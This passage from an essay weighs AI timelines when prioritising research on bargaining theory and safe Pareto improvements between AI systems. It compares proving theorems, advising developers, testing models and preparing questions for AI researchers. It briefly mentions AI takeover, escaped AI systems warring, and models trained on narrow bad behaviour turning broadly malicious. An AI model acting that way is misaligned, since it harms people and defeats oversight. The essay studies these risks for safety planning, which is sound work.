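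Someone unsure which of the two views is right can average the probabilities the views give, weighting each view by how likely they think it is to be right. Groundwork then comes first only if the fast view gets a weight above about 59%.

The 0.6 figure for groundwork depends heavily on how much time groundwork saves, though. It comes entirely from case 1, where AI systems would finish three months late without groundwork, and groundwork saves them six months. If it saved only two months, they would still miss the decision and the groundwork would be worth nothing.

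### Whether to plan mainly for short timelines

In cases 2 and 4, theorists could start next year and still finish in time. Case 1 leaves much less room for delay. This suggests doing the work for short timelines now and leaving the rest until it is clear there is more time.

Forethought accepts part of this, since people who work on short timelines form a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But it warns that some work for long timelines loses value if postponed, such as outreach to students and support for junior politicians who may later hold more influential offices. In bargaining theory, the closest equivalent is training new theorists. Proofs can be left until later, but someone who starts learning the subject three years from now won't be an experienced researcher a year after that.

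Forethought's larger argument is about leverage, by which it means the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. It separates this from how likely the timeline is, and divides impact into two kinds:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

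A short timeline may offer the best chance to reduce takeover risk but not the most leverage, if the future saved would be worth less. Two contributors to the note estimated that a future without a takeover would be about 30–50% more valuable if AI research were fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a handful of people would be more likely to seize power on short timelines. They admitted that they might have ranked the futures differently on another day. On their figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction, but is less convinced that funders can, because new projects take time to absorb money.

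Work on bargaining theory mostly has trajectory impact, so its value is multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose this chance is 60% on short timelines and 80% on long ones. The same improvement in how AI systems bargain then does a third more good on long timelines.

Forethought's argument applies less well to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Two AI systems that had escaped human control could still fight a terrible war, and a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) could still reduce the harm. If bargaining theory kept half its value after a takeover, the multipliers would be 0.8 for short timelines and 0.9 for long ones, so long timelines would have an advantage of only an eighth. Forethought also expects people who work on AI safety to have more influence over AI projects on short timelines, because many of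 them work at or with the leading companies. That influence matters a lot for an idea as obscure as SPIs, which the people running a government project might never hear about.

The opposing argument is that if timelines are short, others have less time to act, so each person's work counts for more. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's Substack, makes this argument with numbers. It starts with estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It then gives extra weight to earlier periods, when fewer people are working on the problem and it's easier to guess which companies, leaders and techniques will matter.

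| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 60. With them, it scores lower, at about 60 against 87. The choice therefore depends on the multipliers, which the post says may be "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

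With these multipliers, the person with fast timelines would prefer groundwork more strongly, by about eight to one. The person with slow timelines would still prefer direct theory, but by only 0.4 to 0.3 instead of 0.6 to 0.1. This probably exaggerates the change, because the model already accounts for work by others in case 3, where AI systems supply the theory first. Reducing the weight of later years because more people will be working then partly counts that work twice.

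Coefficient Giving adds that researchers planning for long timelines have to guess what AI development will look like by then. This is a serious problem for tests of current models, but less so for bargaining theorems. The point about neglect is also less clear for bargaining theory than for AI safety as a whole. The field could stay tiny for years, and then automated researchers could do a hundred times as much work in a few months. But if there is only a 50% chance of this happening before a late decision, a year of human work aimed at that decision keeps about half its value rather than 1%.

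Greenblatt's estimates raise another difficulty for theorists. His median date for the full automation of AI research is early 2031, and he places 60% of decision importance after 2032. If AI systems could also do trustworthy bargaining theory by then, many of the important decisions would fall in case 3, where neither kind of work is worth doing. Human theory would be more valuable if AI systems took several years longer to automate conceptual research.

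Toby Ord takes a middle position in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. He gives a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have an effect, so the risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth. He lists foundational research among work that may take years to have an effect. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

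But his discount for a book accounts only for the chance that it comes too late. A theorem can also become redundant, which is less of a worry for a book that depends on its author's reputation. For the person with slow timelines, direct theory loses 10% of its value because it may come too late and another 30% because AI systems may produce the same results first. For the person with fast timelines, it loses 60% for the first reason and 15% for the second.

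Ord agrees that work done now has an advantage because so few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing late. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he nevertheless favoured a portfolio in which different people specialise in different time horizons. He rejected telling everyone to work on projects that produce results within a year or two. Such a portfolio is easy to achieve in a field with thousands of people, but so few work on bargaining theory for AI that one person's choice may determine whether anyone covers a given horizon.

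### How organisations have divided their effort

CLR has moved much of its research away from theory, and its plans give practical reasons for this rather than timelines. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) assigned most of the organisation's research to experiments with language models. CLR thought many promising ways to reduce the risk of extreme suffering depended on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community, and it wanted the expertise and reputation to work with them. It aimed to become known within the year as a leader in one relevant area.

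The plans left that area open. The candidates included studying how models behave in long interactions with each other, such as negotiations, and making AI systems useful for strategy and other non-empirical research, which Taylor and Cook expected AI companies to neglect. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) instead chose model personas, meaning the characters and preferences that models develop in training. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) explains that malicious personas are an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for an organisation concerned with extreme suffering. Training a model on examples of narrow bad behaviour, for instance, can make it malicious much more generally.

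Alongside the experiments, CLR studied what it calls strategic readiness, meaning when and how an intervention would reliably help. This involves timing, since it includes planning for particular scenarios of AI progress and watching for developments that would make it safe to act. But CLR's stated concern is that well-meant interventions can backfire, which is a reason to delay some of them even if AI arrives soon.

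By 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had two main agendas, personas and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Six of the eight fellows in its summer programme worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy. This split may not reflect CLR's priorities, because it also depends on who applies and who can supervise them. CLR said that a lack of people was holding back its SPI work, and it ran a four-week course in August partly to find people to hire. It also started a programme for independent researchers, whose suggested subjects included the automation of conceptual research.

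Timing more clearly affects priorities within the SPI agenda. DiGiovanni wants people to work now on the conditions for using SPIs and on early mistakes that would rule them out, and to prepare less urgent or less tractable questions for AI systems to work on. He also says that if CLR learns less than it hopes from testing current models, it will put more effort into theory and preparing for automation. He puts less emphasis on the risk that SPIs come too late, because asking companies to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to prioritise using it.

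Other organisations in the field have longer or less definite horizons. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, looks for improvements over "the next 10-20 years (or longer)" that would be unlikely without its support. That statement is undated and may not reflect recent forecasts. Under its 2024 strategy, the foundation starts with a broad portfolio and plans to make larger bets once it has learned what works. It expects changes in AI to alter this approach quickly. One of its tests is whether the work would be done anyway, and it now has to consider whether AI systems might do it.

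In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) set out the agenda behind Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. They expect interactions between AI systems to become more common, sophisticated and consequential as AI controls more of the world. This explains why bargaining theory could matter, but it doesn't determine whether a researcher should start by proving a theorem or running a test.

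### Four ways to spend a year

A researcher in bargaining theory could spend the next year proving a theorem, working out which commitments developers should avoid, testing current models, or preparing questions for AI researchers. The table lists the beliefs that would make each one the top priority.

| Use of the year | Comes first for someone who believes that |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | the decision is at least four years away, people won't trust AI-made theory by then, and the result could change what developers should do |
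| Identifying commitments to avoid | developers could soon rule out SPIs by accident, and simple advice is unlikely to do harm |
| Testing current models | developers would act on clear examples but not on an argument, and later models will make similar mistakes |
| Preparing questions for AI researchers | AI systems will soon be good at conceptual research, but would finish slightly too late without help |

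We can use the earlier numbers to compare advice on commitments with a full theory and with groundwork. Assume as before that the advice takes 18 months to become usable and is worth a quarter of a full theory. In cases 1, 2 and 4, it then arrives in time and before AI systems can supply the theory, so its chance of mattering is 0.85 on fast timelines and 0.7 on slow ones. Suppose also that the advice has a 0.5 chance of being correct and relevant, twice the chance for a full theory or groundwork, because it depends on fewer assumptions.

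| | Value with fast timelines | Value with slow timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Full theory | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Advice on commitments | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Groundwork | 1.80 | 0.30 |

Advice comes second for both people. It is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which of them is right and wants to avoid the worst mistake. It also comes first on fast timelines if groundwork would save less than three months. But these results depend heavily on the assumption that advice is twice as likely to be right. If that probability is 0.25 instead, the values for advice halve, and it falls to last place on fast timelines.

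The table understates the value of advice for two reasons. First, a full theory takes four years, so one year of work completes only part of it, whereas a year might be enough to produce the advice. Second, advice could also help in case 3. If a company were about to write an irreversible rule against SPIs in year 5, four years before AI systems supply the theory, only people could warn it in time.

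Testing has no row of its own because its benefit comes mostly through the advice. A company might follow written advice 20% of the time, but 40% of the time after seeing its own model make a reckless commitment. In that case, the tests would double the value of the advice. If the company would follow the advice anyway, the tests would add little. Researchers also need at least a rough list of bad commitments before testing for them, so a year of testing probably has to start with some of the conceptual work. DiGiovanni expects a library of scenarios that rule out SPIs to help with the tests even if a checklist for developers is a bad idea.

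Proving theorems by hand is worthwhile in fewer situations than the other options, because AI systems may soon do it cheaply. Even someone with slow timelines should spend most of a year of theory work on assumptions and definitions. An exception would be a result that determines which advice to give, such as whether safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) still work when one side commits first. Spending six months on the proof could be worthwhile if existing AI systems can't produce it and a company is about to act on the answer.

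Preparing questions needs the most precise timing, because the groundwork window is only δ wide. Precise timing matters less for someone with fast timelines who expects many bargaining decisions over several years, because having the theory six months earlier would probably help with at least some of them.

The researcher's skills may matter more than any of these differences. A game theorist who would need six months to learn to run experiments on language models should probably leave the testing to someone else, while an engineer could be three times as productive at testing as at theory. On the numbers above, a threefold advantage would change the ranking for the person with fast timelines, for whom groundwork is worth only 2.4 times as much as direct theory.

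Forecasts could also change during the year, as they did between August and November 2026. A researcher who starts with the commitments can turn the same examples into tests or into questions for AI systems, depending on the new forecasts. Someone halfway through a long proof can hand it to an AI system if they have written down exactly what they are trying to prove.
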